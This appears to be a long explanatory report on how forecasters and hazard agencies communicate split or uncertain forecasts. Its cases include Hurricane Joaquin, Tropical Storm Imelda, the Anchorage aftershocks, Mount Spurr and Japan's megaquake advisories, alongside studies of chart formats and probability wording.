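Fortune's *Hurricane Joaquin no longer seen as major threat to U.S* (2015) reported on Friday that the governors of New Jersey, Virginia, Maryland and both Carolinas had declared states of emergency. North Carolina's order came on Thursday, as the forecast tracks were shifting away from the coast. These orders were not false alarms, because a separate weather front was already soaking the region. Since Wednesday, the Center had warned in its key messages of heavy rain whether or not Joaquin came ashore. The rain caused record-breaking flooding in the southeast, and North Carolina kept its order in force until 9 October, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Governor McCrory Lifts State of Emergency* (2015).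 The forecast was much less split on the rain than on the hurricane, and the Center communicated the two risks separately.

Researchers still disagree about why most models went wrong. Brennan, Penny and Majumdar (2016), in *An Analysis of Model Track Forecast Errors in Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, found that the other models did not take the storm far enough south into the Bahamas. Joaquin was stronger and deeper in the European model, so winds in a different layer may have steered it. Weng and colleagues also blamed the storm's starting structure. When they ran HWRF from their own starting conditions, it correctly turned the storm away. But *Track Uncertainty in High-Resolution HWRF Ensemble Forecasts of Hurricane Joaquin* (2019) compared HWRF members that hit the coast with members that missed, and traced the difference to the surrounding steering winds rather than the storm's structure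 or position. Experts had not settled the question years later, so forecasters had little chance of knowing that week which branch deserved more weight.

### The danger closer to hand

Joaquin's severe outcome happened in the Bahamas, which it reached as a major hurricane, although the split over the US coast drew most of the attention. There, too, the official track ran between the models. On Wednesday morning it lay north of the British and European tracks, which went deeper into the islands. The Center's Tuesday afternoon forecast for Thursday afternoon had put the storm about 110 nautical miles too far north.

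The cargo ship El Faro sailed from Florida towards Puerto Rico on Tuesday evening and sank near the storm's centre on Thursday morning, killing all 33 people aboard. WOKV's *Hurricane Joaquin track not "well-behaved", drove forecasting errors passed to El Faro*, based on the federal investigation, describes the weather files that the captain received by email. One sent 33 hours before the main impact put the storm 111 nautical miles from its eventual position and gave wind speeds 45 knots too low. Part of the problem was delay. The files took hours to prepare, and a software fault made one of them repeat an old track, so the ship was at one point working with information 21 hours old. The middle track also contributed, because a file with one position for the storm could not show the captain that the best model put it farther south.

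### Tropical Storm Imelda, 2025

South Carolina's governor declared a state of emergency for Imelda on Friday 26 September 2025, before the storm had formed. Forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that it would become strong enough to be named within 48 hours, but they were not sure where it would go. The meteorologist Alan Gerard told Scientific American that it was hard to know which scenario for its path was more likely until a centre formed. He thought that might happen by midday on Saturday, and that research flights and extra weather balloons would help by the end of the weekend.

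The answer came roughly on that schedule. Norcross (2025), in *Imelda's landfall unlikely in Southeast but rainfall impacts expected*, credits Google DeepMind's AI weather model with leading the way on Saturday in forecasting the storm's sharp turn out to sea. By midday on Sunday, every model showed some version of the turn. Norcross was cautious about how much this proves, because 2025 had been a fairly quiet season and was the first in which he had looked closely at AI models. The same caution applies to the European model, which became famous for its success with Sandy and Joaquin. Henson notes that it and the GFS were virtually tied on hurricane track forecasts from 2011 to 2014.

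On Sunday Norcross had "high confidence" in the turn. That afternoon the National Hurricane Center, in *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 9* (2025), still called its long-range track a "low confidence forecast" because of the recent large changes. Both could be right because the models by then agreed on the route and differed mainly in how fast the storm would travel along it. The Center put its track between the GFS and the European model, closest to the average of DeepMind's ensemble. A storm could easily follow this middle track, unlike one drawn between a landfall and a turn out to sea. The remaining doubt mattered to people in Bermuda, who needed to know when the storm would pass, but hardly at all to people in South Carolina.

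The governor lifted the emergency on Monday the 29th, after three days. In the announcement, *Governor Henry McMaster Rescinds State of Emergency for Tropical Storm Imelda* (South Carolina Governor's Office, 2025), he said the state was fortunate to have avoided the worst and would keep watching the storm. Like putting crews on standby in the snow example, declaring the emergency was an early step that officials could reverse once the forecast had settled on one outcome.

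### For and against the middle track

Forecasters have good reasons to put an official track between two groups of models. Averaging several models is usually more accurate than relying on any one of them, because their errors partly cancel. A middle track also limits later corrections. If two branches end 600 nautical miles apart and the official track is halfway between them, moving it to either branch shifts it by only about 300. Henson writes that the Center tries to avoid "windshield-wiper" swings, which could confuse the public. States preparing for the same storm also need a common forecast, and if the Center published two tracks, each governor could choose the more convenient one.

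Forecasting a middle track improves accuracy less than it seems to when the forecast is really split. The Center measures track error as the distance between the forecast position and the actual one (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2016, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). If the two branches are 600 nautical miles apart and equally likely, a forecaster who picks one is right half the time and 600 miles off the other half, for an average error of 300 miles. The middle track is always 300 miles off, so its average error is the same. If one branch has a 60 percent chance, picking it lowers the average error to 240 miles, while the middle track's error stays at 300. In a split, the middle track avoids the largest error but is never right.

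That drawback would have been worth accepting on Wednesday evening, when most of the models pointed to a landfall. If the forecasters had simply followed them, the reversal would have been even larger. Even with the smoothing, the official forecast position for the following Monday evening moved about 400 nautical miles east between Wednesday and Thursday nights. A middle track also had some support, since on Thursday morning the GFS and the British model took Joaquin roughly north, between the landfall models and the European one (*Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 15*, 2015). The Penn State ensemble divided almost evenly into hits and misses, but that split doesn't show how many tracks passed close to the coast.

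The drawback is clearer for people who look only at the line showing the forecast track. A middle track must still either cross the coast or miss it, so a 50 percent chance of landfall looks like a yes or a no. Of the ten official forecasts from Tuesday afternoon to Thursday night, only the two on Wednesday evening took Hurricane Joaquin's centre inland. Treating one value or the edge of a range as what will happen is a mistake called a deterministic reading. Anyone who read the track this way would have seen a miss, then a hit, then a miss, while the forecasters thought throughout that both were possible.

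Moving the track in small steps also means that the published track can differ from the forecasters' best estimate. On Thursday afternoon they wrote that more eastward changes were "likely", while their track was still well west of most models. If forecasters expect the next revision to go in a particular direction, the current track is not their best estimate. A probability that is a best estimate has no predictable direction of change. In the snow example, the evening's 40 percent was already the average of the morning's two possible figures, weighted by how likely each was, so nobody could say in advance which way it would move. Readers of Thursday's discussion knew that the threat to the coast was probably smaller than the map suggested, but people who saw only the map did not.

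Joaquin's official errors three to five days ahead were more than double the average of the previous five years, according to the Center's review of the storm, quoted by WOKV. The season's long-range forecasts also tended to lie northwest of where storms went, which Cangialosi and Franklin attribute largely to Joaquin. Yet across all the season's storms, only the European model consistently beat the official track a day and a half or more ahead. A bad result in one split forecast is therefore a weak argument against averaging models in general, though it is a better argument against showing only the averaged track when the ensemble members split.

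In 2015 the Center issued key messages alongside its single official forecast for Joaquin. In Wednesday's messages it described both a direct hit by a major hurricane and a track out to sea, and told people in the Bahamas to finish preparing whatever happened later. But it gave no probability for either US outcome. "A wide range of outcomes is possible" fits a storm with a 10 percent chance of landfall as well as one with a 60 percent chance, and many people following the cost-loss rule would make different choices in the two cases. The Center could have added a sentence giving the chance that Joaquin's centre would cross the US coast, without drawing a second track or giving up its single official forecast.

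## Which formats let people see that there are two likely outcomes?

A sentence with a landfall probability would have shown people that Joaquin had two likely routes. But many people first see a forecast as a picture, and a picture can hide the split. Suppose the city's snow ensemble has 30 members near 1 inch and 20 near 20 inches, and the city draws it as a shaded band. The band would run from about 1 to 20 inches whether it held the middle 95 percent of members or only the middle half, so it would cover amounts that no member predicts. A median line would lie along the bottom edge, at about 1 inch. If the city drew all 50 members as separate lines, the space between the two groups would be blank.

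### Separate lines or a shaded band

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested whether readers notice this difference. They took temperature projections up to 2099 from 22 climate models and made three artificial sets from them: one spread evenly, one shaped like a bell curve and one with two groups. They recruited 480 people in the United States and kept the answers of 440. Each person saw either the real projections or one of the artificial sets, and saw only one of four kinds of chart. Two kinds showed separate lines, either all 22 or a sample of 9 that covered the same range. The other two showed a median line inside a band for 95 percent of the projections, and one of these added an inner band for the middle 50 percent.

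The two groups in the bimodal set were distinct only late in the century. According to the published settings, their centres were three to four standard deviations apart in 2099 but only about one apart in 2050, which is too close for two bell curves to show separate peaks.

Participants picked the shape that best matched the whole chart, and then the shape that best matched the spread in 2099. For each pair of charts, Zou and colleagues estimated the difference in how often people chose correctly. They gave each estimate a 95 percent credible interval, which holds the true difference with 95 percent probability if their statistical model is sound. When the interval includes zero, either chart could be the better one. The bimodal set gave these results:

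| Comparison, bimodal set only | Matching the whole chart | Matching the spread in 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 lines against either band | Lines better, interval excludes zero | Lines ahead, interval includes zero |
| 22 lines against 9 lines | 22 lines better | 22 lines better |
| 9 lines against the double band | Lines ahead, but less certain | Lines 2 points behind (from 22 behind to 17 ahead) |
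| 9 lines against the single band | Lines ahead, but less certain | Lines 5 points behind (from 22 behind to 11 ahead) |

Showing all 22 lines helped people recognise the split when they judged the whole chart. Showing nine lines was not clearly better than showing a band. Fewer than 30 people saw each combination of chart and shape, so the intervals are wide and a useful effect is still possible. The 22 lines had their largest advantage with the evenly spread set, where they beat the double band by 64 percentage points (interval 43 to 81).

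Part of the advantage of line charts may come from how people were tested. The answers to the whole-chart question were drawings with 15 lines, so people who had seen lines could match one line chart with another, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The answers to the 2099 question were strips of dots, and the advantage of 22 lines over the bands was no longer certain in the bimodal case.

The bands also made people assume a bell curve. When the projections had some other shape, people who saw bands chose the bell curve more often than people who saw lines. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 10 of 12 comparisons for the double band and 6 of 12 for the single band. People who saw lines were also better at recognising a bell curve when the projections did form one, so bands have no clear advantage for seeing a forecast's shape, even when that shape is a bell curve.

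A sample of lines has to include the rare outcomes without exaggerating them. Zou and colleagues chose the nine lines closest to nine evenly spaced percentiles, from the lowest projection to the highest. For the snow ensemble, this method would give five lines at 1 inch and four at 20, which is close to the true shares. But if only one member in 50 predicted the big storm, one of the nine lines would still show it, making a 2 percent chance look like 11 percent.

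### Fading the outliers

Forecasters may want some lines to stand out more than others, for example because they trust some models more. In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 796. They made lines in the nine-line chart thinner or fainter wherever few other projections lay nearby. They tested five strengths of thinning and five of fading, and compared these charts with the plain one from the first experiment.

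Fading and thinning hardly changed how well people recognised the shape. Of 60 comparisons with the plain chart, one showed a clear improvement, a gain of 13 percentage points (3 to 22) for the bimodal set with the strongest contrast in thickness. That one result could easily be luck. The statistical model also assumed that fading has the same effect on every shape, so it was poorly suited to detecting an effect specific to split forecasts.

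Fading changed the range that people considered realistic. Participants chose between two dots as the realistic upper limit, one at or above the highest projection and one slightly lower. In all 16 comparisons in the first experiment, people who saw lines chose the higher dot far more often than people who saw bands. In the second, fading the outermost lines to about a quarter of full strength made people 23 percentage points (4 to 43) less likely to choose the higher dot in the bimodal set. Fading them to a tenth had a smaller effect, 14 points, with an interval that included zero. This is odd if people give less weight to fainter lines. Thinning had little effect. Only 2 percent of participants reported that they couldn't see the faintest lines, while 24 percent chose the lower dot, so most of those who chose it had seen the lines and discounted them.

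Zou and colleagues suggest that fading outlying forecasts could keep them visible without making them look as likely as the rest. Fading could be harmful in a hazard forecast, though. If 4 of the city's 50 members had the big storm, their lines would be the outliers, and fading them would lead some readers not to prepare for the storm. Under the cost-loss rule, an 8 percent chance is enough for many users to act on.

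### Dots and animation

A dot plot lets readers count dots to find a probability that they would have to judge by eye from lines. The snow ensemble could be drawn as 20 dots, with twelve at 1 inch and eight at 20 inches, which shows both the gap and the 40 percent chance of the big storm. An animated plot shows one ensemble member at a time, so the viewer sees 1 inch in some frames and 20 inches in others, but never the 8.6-inch average. Animation is less exact than dots because the viewer sees a random sample, and in 20 frames the big storm would appear about eight times, give or take two.

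Earlier studies cited by Zou and colleagues support both displays. Animated plots worked better than error bars when people judged how reliably one quantity exceeds another, and dot plots improved decisions about public transport. Neither study was designed to test forecasts with two modes. There is more evidence for icon arrays, which are related to dot plots and use a grid of small symbols to show how many people out of a hundred will be affected. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) lists more than a dozen studies, mostly from medicine, in which icon arrays improved understanding or led people to avoid risks. Weather forecasters rarely use icon arrays because they usually need a map.

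### Mistaking a range for a prediction

Some readers do not realise that a picture shows uncertainty at all. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this deterministic reading, described earlier, the deterministic construal error. In a common example, noted by Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, people may take the two ends of a range for tomorrow's temperature as the day's low and high. A reader could likewise take a range of 1 to 20 inches to mean that the snow will start light and become heavy, when the city will probably get either about 1 inch or about 20.

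People can misread separate lines too. The University of Utah's *Study: Interpreting hurricane forecasts displays can be difficult for general public* reports significant misunderstandings of both the hurricane cone and maps with many possible storm tracks. So the results for line charts of temperature may not carry over to maps, where a line through a town can look like a prediction for that town.

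People can also misread a probability as a deterministic forecast. When asked what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means, most people in the studies that Fundel and colleagues cite chose rain in 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the time. The correct answer was rain on 30 percent of days with such a forecast. Someone who expects rain in 30 percent of the area will think a completely dry day proves the forecast wrong.

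But the result depends heavily on which answers people can choose from. Ripberger and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Juanchich and Sirota offered a simpler correct answer, that 30 percent of simulations predict rain in the forecast area, and the vast majority of people chose correctly. This wording would suit a split forecast because it describes what an ensemble is. For example, a forecaster could say, "20 of our 50 forecasts bring about 20 inches of snow, and the other 30 bring about 1 inch."

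Design can remove some of the cues that mislead people. When Fundel and colleagues built a forecast display for German emergency managers, they left the median off the box plots because an emphasised middle draws attention away from the uncertainty, and they left off the end caps because these could look like upper limits. They showed probability in shades of a single colour so that people would not confuse it with the yellow, orange, red and violet of official warnings. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments that compared the usual outline of a tornado warning area, which gives no probability, with five formats that do. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more, but the colour-coded versions caused several misunderstandings.

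### Words and numbers

In the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, people tended to read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse. Someone may take a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5 percent, but a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15 percent. People also often reserved "improbable" for events with a chance of around 1 percent, although forecasters may use it for 10 or 20 percent. In a split forecast, probability words may therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate the chance of the severe outcome.

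The choice of verb also matters. People who were shown a forecast and asked what "can" happen tended to choose the most extreme values, and when asked what "will" happen they chose the most likely ones. For the snow ensemble, those values would be 20 inches and 1 inch. A forecaster who writes only that 20 inches can fall, or only that about an inch is likely, leaves out one of the two outcomes, even though both statements are true.

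Negative phrases such as "the hurricane is unlikely to hit" draw attention to the miss, while positive ones such as "there is a small chance that it will hit" draw attention to the landfall. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) report six experiments on such wording and advise against the negative form. Forecasters can't avoid emphasis altogether, but they can state both outcomes with their probabilities.

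The usual remedy is to put the number next to the word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". Ripberger and colleagues found strong evidence that this helps, but no consistent advantage of percentages over frequencies such as "3 in 10". They rate the research on words as generally weaker than the research on whether people can use probabilities, because many of the studies on words were less representative or less relevant to weather. Cross, Lenhardt and Ripberger found that most of the probability phrases used by local US forecast offices had no qualifier, such as "a chance" without "small" or "good" in front, and that the public agreed least about what these phrases mean.

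### Can the public use probabilities?

Weather services have often withheld probabilities because they feared that lay people would misunderstand them, take unwise risks or lose trust. Fundel and colleagues, some of whom work at the German weather service, argue that people understand probabilities when they are presented clearly, and that surveys show many people want them. Their stronger argument is that a forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning decides for users who would act at different probabilities. In a survey they cite, about 30 percent of German emergency managers would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50 percent, while about 35 percent would wait until it reached 70 percent.

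The broadest evidence comes from a review by Ripberger and colleagues, who found 327 studies through database searches in 2019 and 2020, earlier reviews and citations. Nearly all the studies that compared simple probabilities with single-value forecasts found that the probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. The published version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully.

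A vague reminder that nobody can know the future may reduce trust, which is a reason not to fill a split forecast with general disclaimers. In some studies, a graphic with a single definite forecast led more people to protect themselves. An official who wants everyone to evacuate might therefore prefer to hide the chance that nothing will happen, but people who stay home after reading a 40 percent forecast may have good reasons that the official doesn't know about.

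People already add uncertainty to single numbers. In a 2006 online survey, described in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth gave 1,465 Americans hypothetical decisions. Some respondents managed a reservoir that would flood a town after 4 inches of rain, and others grew fruit that a frost would ruin. Either loss would cost $100,000, and protection cost $10,000 or $20,000. Excluding 232 people who gave the same answer to every forecast, 72 percent of the fruit growers would pay for protection if the forecast low was 33°F, one degree above freezing. They evidently allowed for an error of at least a degree.

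That habit helps when outcomes cluster around the forecast, but not when the forecast is the average of a split ensemble. The survey also shows that people can understand a forecast without following the cost-loss rule. Under that rule, doubling the price of protection raises the probability at which protection is worthwhile from 10 to 20 percent, but respondents protected themselves about as often at either price. Each person saw only one price and had no money at stake, which may explain the result.

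### Tools for particular users

Fundel and colleagues also recorded which forecast displays emergency managers opened during two real storms, Xavier and Herwart, in October 2017. Their online system, FeWIS Pro, offered five displays, including a map of the chance that wind, rain or thunderstorms would pass a warning threshold. The records came from shared accounts in the area that the storms reached first, 93 for Xavier and 114 for Herwart. The map was the most popular display in both storms. For Xavier, users began looking about 24 hours ahead, before the first official notice. In a survey of 100 users, 88 percent wanted to keep receiving the probabilities, although the average rating for ease of understanding was 3.4 out of 5.

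The second most popular display in Herwart was the box plot, which would hide a split for the same reason as a shaded band. The threshold display would show the gap in the snow ensemble, because the chances of more than 5, 10 and 15 inches would all be 40 percent. In a bell-shaped forecast, those chances would fall steadily as the threshold rose. A trained user could learn to look for equal chances across thresholds, but they are easy to overlook.

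Probabilities alone may leave users unsure what to do. Météo-France, the French weather service, gave its commercial customers a tool that shows the chance of passing any threshold they choose. Ponzano and colleagues report that customers rarely use it, mainly because they don't know at what probability they should act. Road managers and transport operators tend to want a clear instruction to act or do nothing. Energy companies make more use of probabilities because they deal with the weather every day and often have staff trained in statistics.

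Météo-France built prototypes around particular decisions. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, its staff and the organisers chose a matrix that combines the severity and probability of heat stress into one of three levels of no risk, caution or alert. The probability thresholds were 11, 23 and 52 percent, or about 6, 12 and 27 of the 51 European ensemble members. Ponzano and colleagues later checked the matrix against 12 August 2024, the hottest day of the year in Paris and the day after the Olympics ended. It gave the right level five days ahead, while single forecasts from the models were too low until the day before. This check covered only one hot day, so it can't show how often the matrix would raise an alert before a cool day. Forecasters had a demonstration version during the Games but didn't have time to get used to it.

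A second prototype uses a six-step scale to show winegrowers near Bordeaux how much they would gain by protecting their vines from frost, based on their costs and losses. In a simulation covering five years of spring frosts at 20 weather stations, growers who followed it would have spent less than growers who relied on a single forecast. This test also used past forecasts, and no grower made decisions with the tool.

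A single level or colour is convenient, but it hides whether the forecast is split. With only three levels, a moderate chance of dangerous heat can look the same as near-certain heat that is merely uncomfortable. That may not matter to an event organiser who only needs to know whether to act today. It matters more to one planning for both outcomes, because shade and extra water may be enough for uncomfortable heat, while a chance of dangerous heat may mean preparing to cancel.

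Scenarios designed for a particular user can keep the two outcomes separate. *Ensemble Weather Forecasting Scenarios Tailored to Users' Needs* (Roubelat, Mounier and colleagues, 2026) reduces an ensemble to a few scenarios for wind-energy companies. Wind turbines shut down when the wind becomes dangerous, so grouping forecasts by power output could show a split that grouping them by weather maps would miss.

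### Missing evidence

Among these studies, only Zou and colleagues' experiments used forecasts built to have two modes. The two groups of lines lay at equal distances on either side of the median and represented two plausible climates, not a disaster and an ordinary day. Participants were asked to recognise a shape and judge an upper limit, but not to make a decision. Zou and colleagues leave decisions, trust and willingness to act for later work, so it is still unknown whether people who see two groups of lines prepare better than people who see a band.

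The wider research has other limits. Ripberger and colleagues report that participants in the experiments on numerical probabilities were rarely representative of the American public. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, a review of earlier reviews on communicating risk, found that most of those reviews concern health and that studies from North America and Europe are overrepresented.

Officials are especially hard to study because they are few and busy when it matters. *There's a Chance of What?* (2022) describes a project that assesses how well forecasters, emergency managers and the public handle numbers, but officials need more than numeracy to use a split forecast. The records from Xavier and Herwart come from officials making real decisions, but they show only which displays people opened, not what those people understood or did.

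## How do other hazard agencies announce a danger that will probably not arrive?

Agencies that monitor earthquakes, volcanoes and asteroids often have to announce a danger that will probably not arrive, with little more experimental evidence to guide them than weather forecasters have. The outcome of a hurricane forecast is known within days, but a volcano can stay restless for a year, and an earthquake agency may issue a warning when the chance of disaster is well below 1 percent. Since 2018, agencies in the United States, Japan and Europe have handled such cases in public, using quite different methods.

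### Aftershocks in Anchorage

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck just north of Anchorage, Alaska, on 30 November 2018. Large earthquakes set off smaller ones, called aftershocks, which become rarer with time, but occasionally a larger earthquake follows. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the example of Japan in 2011, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake came two days before the magnitude 9.1 one. Nobody can tell at the time whether a larger earthquake will follow, so the USGS publishes probabilities for earthquakes of different sizes.

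On the day of the Anchorage earthquake, the USGS gave a better than 99 percent chance of another earthquake of at least magnitude 3 within a week and expected 20 to 2,200 of them, in wording that the earthquake news site Temblor (2018) reproduced. A day later it put the chance of more magnitude 5 aftershocks at 88 percent, as the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Why the 7.0 earthquake was felt differently across Anchorage* (2018). By 3 December it had enough data on the sequence to narrow the 20 to 2,200 range to between 47 and 110 for the next week. In *2018 Anchorage Earthquake* (2018), it also gave a 3 percent chance of an earthquake larger than magnitude 7 that week, leaving readers to work out the 97 percent chance that none would occur.

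No larger earthquake followed. The Alaska Earthquake Center's *2018 M7.1 Anchorage Earthquake* puts the largest aftershock at magnitude 5.7, six minutes after the main shock and before anyone could have published a forecast. The USGS had no alert to cancel, because its December update told people to expect more shaking but didn't order them to do anything. Later updates could just give lower numbers. An all-clear would have been wrong anyway, since a USGS report, *On the Potential Duration of the Aftershock Sequence of the 2018 Anchorage Earthquake*, estimated that earthquakes would take between two and a half years and three decades to return to their normal rate.

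The Anchorage forecast listed probabilities by magnitude. For a later sequence in Puerto Rico, the USGS also described three scenarios for the next 30 days and ranked them by likelihood. Its *Evening Update* of 16 January 2020 gave a 79 percent chance to the most likely scenario, in which aftershocks would keep becoming less frequent. The agency added that "only one of these scenarios will occur". Without that sentence, someone could read the ranked list as a series of stages or expect a blend of all three. The update also noted that the 79 percent was the same as the day before, so that regular readers could see whether the odds were changing.

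### Mount Spurr

Mount Spurr is an ice-covered volcano about 75 miles west of Anchorage. In April 2024 earthquakes beneath it became more frequent and the ground began to swell, probably because magma was rising. Rising magma may erupt or stall underground, and the two cases look much alike at first.

On 6 February 2025 the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025) set out three scenarios for Mount Spurr. The first was a "failed eruption", in which the magma never reaches the surface and the earthquakes, swelling and heat fade over weeks or months. The second was an explosive eruption of Crater Peak, a vent on the volcano's side, like those of 1953 and 1992. The observatory called these two "equally likely" and the third, an eruption from the summit, less likely. It named and described the outcome with no eruption and listed it first, which neither the Joaquin nor the Anchorage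 forecasts had done.

Twelve days later the broadcaster NTD ran the headline *50 Percent Chance of Volcanic Eruption in Alaska's Mount Spurr* (2025). This was close, but the observatory had not given a percentage. If its three scenarios covered every possibility and the first two, one of which was no eruption, were equally likely, then the chance of no eruption was below 50 percent, because the third scenario was also possible. The chance of some kind of eruption was therefore above 50 percent.

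Flights on 7 and 11 March found much more volcanic gas, with sulphur dioxide from the summit up from under 50 tonnes a day in December to about 450. In *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months has increased* (2025), the observatory judged an explosive eruption the most likely of four scenarios and called an eruption "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months. It said that stronger tremor, more gas and melting ice would probably come before an eruption, perhaps by days or weeks, while a decline in earthquakes, gas and swelling would make one less likely. These signs work like triggers, though the observatory gave no numbers for them.

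The signs then weakened. In its *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025*, the observatory lowered the likelihood of an eruption and drew the possible outcomes as a branching line, with one branch ending in an eruption and another in none. It told readers that the outcome was harder to judge because bad weather had stopped gas flights since 21 March. On 28 May the observatory reported that the magma had stalled and pointed out that most such intrusions never reach the surface. The *Volcanic Activity Notice* of 20 August 2025 put the chance of an eruption soon at "extremely low" and returned the alert level to normal. The notice gave the reasons, rightly offered no apology, and described the remaining gas and small earthquakes as usual for a volcano where magma has risen without erupting.

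The official alert level stayed at Advisory, the second lowest of four, throughout the spring, although the observatory thought an eruption likely. It reserved the higher levels for an eruption expected within hours or days. Pilots and officials could therefore learn how urgent the danger was from the level and how probable it was from the scenarios. Anyone looking only at the level would have missed the large change in March, but a level that changed with every estimate would be a poor signal to leave or avoid the area.

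The observatory mainly assessed the volcano. It also described the likely ashfall, up to a quarter of an inch on nearby communities, told people how to prepare, and referred them to the National Weather Service for official ash warnings. The city of Anchorage raised its own alert level, according to *Anchorage on alert as fears of Mount Spurr, Alaska volcano eruption grow* (Fox 10 Phoenix, 2025).

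The weak point was the lack of numbers. "Likely" could mean 55 percent or 85 percent, and the severity of an eruption may push readers towards the higher figure. The choice of precedents also mattered. In March the observatory compared the high carbon dioxide readings with those before the 2009 eruption of Redoubt, another Alaskan volcano. In April it noted that the March emission rates also resembled those of 2004, when Spurr showed unrest but did not erupt. Spurr also had earthquake swarms without erupting in 1979, 1982 and 1989. A count of past episodes alongside the March scenarios would have made a quiet ending less surprising.

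### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan's system grew out of the 2011 disaster, when a great earthquake struck two days after a smaller one. The government therefore decided to tell people whenever a large earthquake raised the odds of a far larger one. The Nankai Trough, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another off Japan's Pacific coast, has repeatedly produced great earthquakes.

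On 8 August 2024, at 4:42 p.m., a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at the southwestern end of the Nankai Trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency announced at 5 p.m. that it was investigating, convened experts half an hour later and issued its first Nankai Trough megaquake advisory at 7:15 p.m. According to the agency's *The First Nankai Trough Earthquake Information since the System Began* (2024, in Japanese), an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more follows one of magnitude 7 or more within a week about once in several hundred cases worldwide. For the Nankai Trough, that was several times the usual chance.

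The government asked people to go on with daily life while checking their supplies, furniture and evacuation routes, and to be ready to leave quickly. Kagawa Prefecture's notice that evening distinguished the advisory from the higher "megaquake warning", under which some people must evacuate before any earthquake. In *Requests Following the Hyuganada Sea Earthquake and Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory*, Nakamura (2024), the governor of Ehime, told residents that the situation "may be resolved without anything happening", which few officials say so plainly on the first day.

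The mild advice fits the cost-loss rule. If the chance was one in 300, a precaution was worth taking only if it cost less than about a three-hundredth of the loss it would prevent. Checking a water supply costs almost nothing. Closing a beach in the busiest holiday week of the summer is much harder to judge, because the decision depends on how many swimmers could escape a tsunami. Nichinan, the city nearest the earthquake, banned swimming (Yamaguchi 2024, *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion*).

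The agency published an update every evening. The government ended its call for special care at 5 p.m. on 15 August, after the one week set by the rules. No great earthquake had occurred. The agency warned that the danger fades with time but does not reach zero, and that a great earthquake could strike without an advisory.

#### How residents and businesses responded

The best evidence on how residents responded comes from online surveys by Yasumoto, a disaster researcher at the University of Tokyo. The first, on 9 to 11 August, covered 9,400 people, 200 from each prefecture. About four in five had heard of the advisory. Of those who had heard of it and lived in the officially designated risk area, 21 percent checked their food and water and 9 percent checked that their furniture was secure (Yasumoto, 2026, *Residents' Reactions and Challenges after the August 2024 Nankai Trough Earthquake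 Information*).

A second survey three months later showed that the advisory mostly prompted further preparation by people who were already prepared. In the risk area, 35 percent of those with an emergency water supply bought more water, compared with 10 percent of those with none. Of those whose furniture was not fixed to the wall, under 4 percent fixed it. Travel changed much more, with 36 percent of the 598 people who had trips planned for that week changing or cancelling them. They did so about as often when their destination was outside the risk area. These figures come from members of an online panel recalling their own behaviour.

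Yasumoto (2024) reported preliminary figures from the same survey showing that about a fifth of those who had heard of the advisory took it as a prediction that an earthquake would come. Around 30 percent wondered whether it was really safe to carry on as normal, and about a quarter did not know which precautions to take. Jiji Press quoted Yasumoto's colleague Sekiya, who thought people had heard the permission to live normally more clearly than the call for care because the message was ambiguous.

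The announcement that the week was over went somewhat better. About 40 percent of those who heard it felt relieved, between 25 and 30 percent worried about whether it was safe to relax, and fewer than 4 percent concluded that they no longer needed to prepare.

Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed local governments and companies and published the answers in *Survey Results on Responses to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Information* (2024, in Japanese). About 70 percent of the 571 municipalities set up a disaster headquarters, while 30 municipalities opened shelters, 37 cancelled or postponed events and 5 issued evacuation notices. Only about a fifth had known the system well enough to act at once. One city cancelled some events but went ahead with its largest fireworks display. Of 337 transport, tourism and other firms, 22 slowed or suspended trains or other services. Hotels reported many cancellations,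 and some travel firms waived their fees.

One municipality asked the government to issue advisories without fear of false alarms. Another expected repeated false alarms to make advisories less effective, a concern that studies of trust after false alarms address. Several wanted a single national list of what residents and firms should do. One found the phrase "end of the call for special care" hard to understand and asked for a proper cancellation. In the quiet aftermath, one city sent staff in pairs to about 2,400 households or individuals, and about 1,300 of them then drew up personal evacuation plans.

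In Tokushima Prefecture's 2024 survey, which anyone there could answer, 72 percent of 2,963 respondents still wanted an advisory even if the chance of an earthquake rose only slightly. In its December 2024 review of the response, the government promised that the Cabinet Office and the Meteorological Agency would hold prompt joint press conferences and use clearer diagrams.

#### The later advisories off northern Japan

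A separate advisory covers the coast off Hokkaido and Sanriku, where the 2011 earthquake struck. The agency first issued it at 2 a.m. on 9 December 2025, after a strong earthquake off Aomori late the previous evening. Yasumoto surveyed 9,400 people again within two days. Among people in the target area who had heard of the advisory, 28 percent checked their supplies and 16 percent checked their furniture, both higher than in 2024. People in northern Japan remember 2011 well and had just felt severe shaking, so better wording may explain little of the rise.

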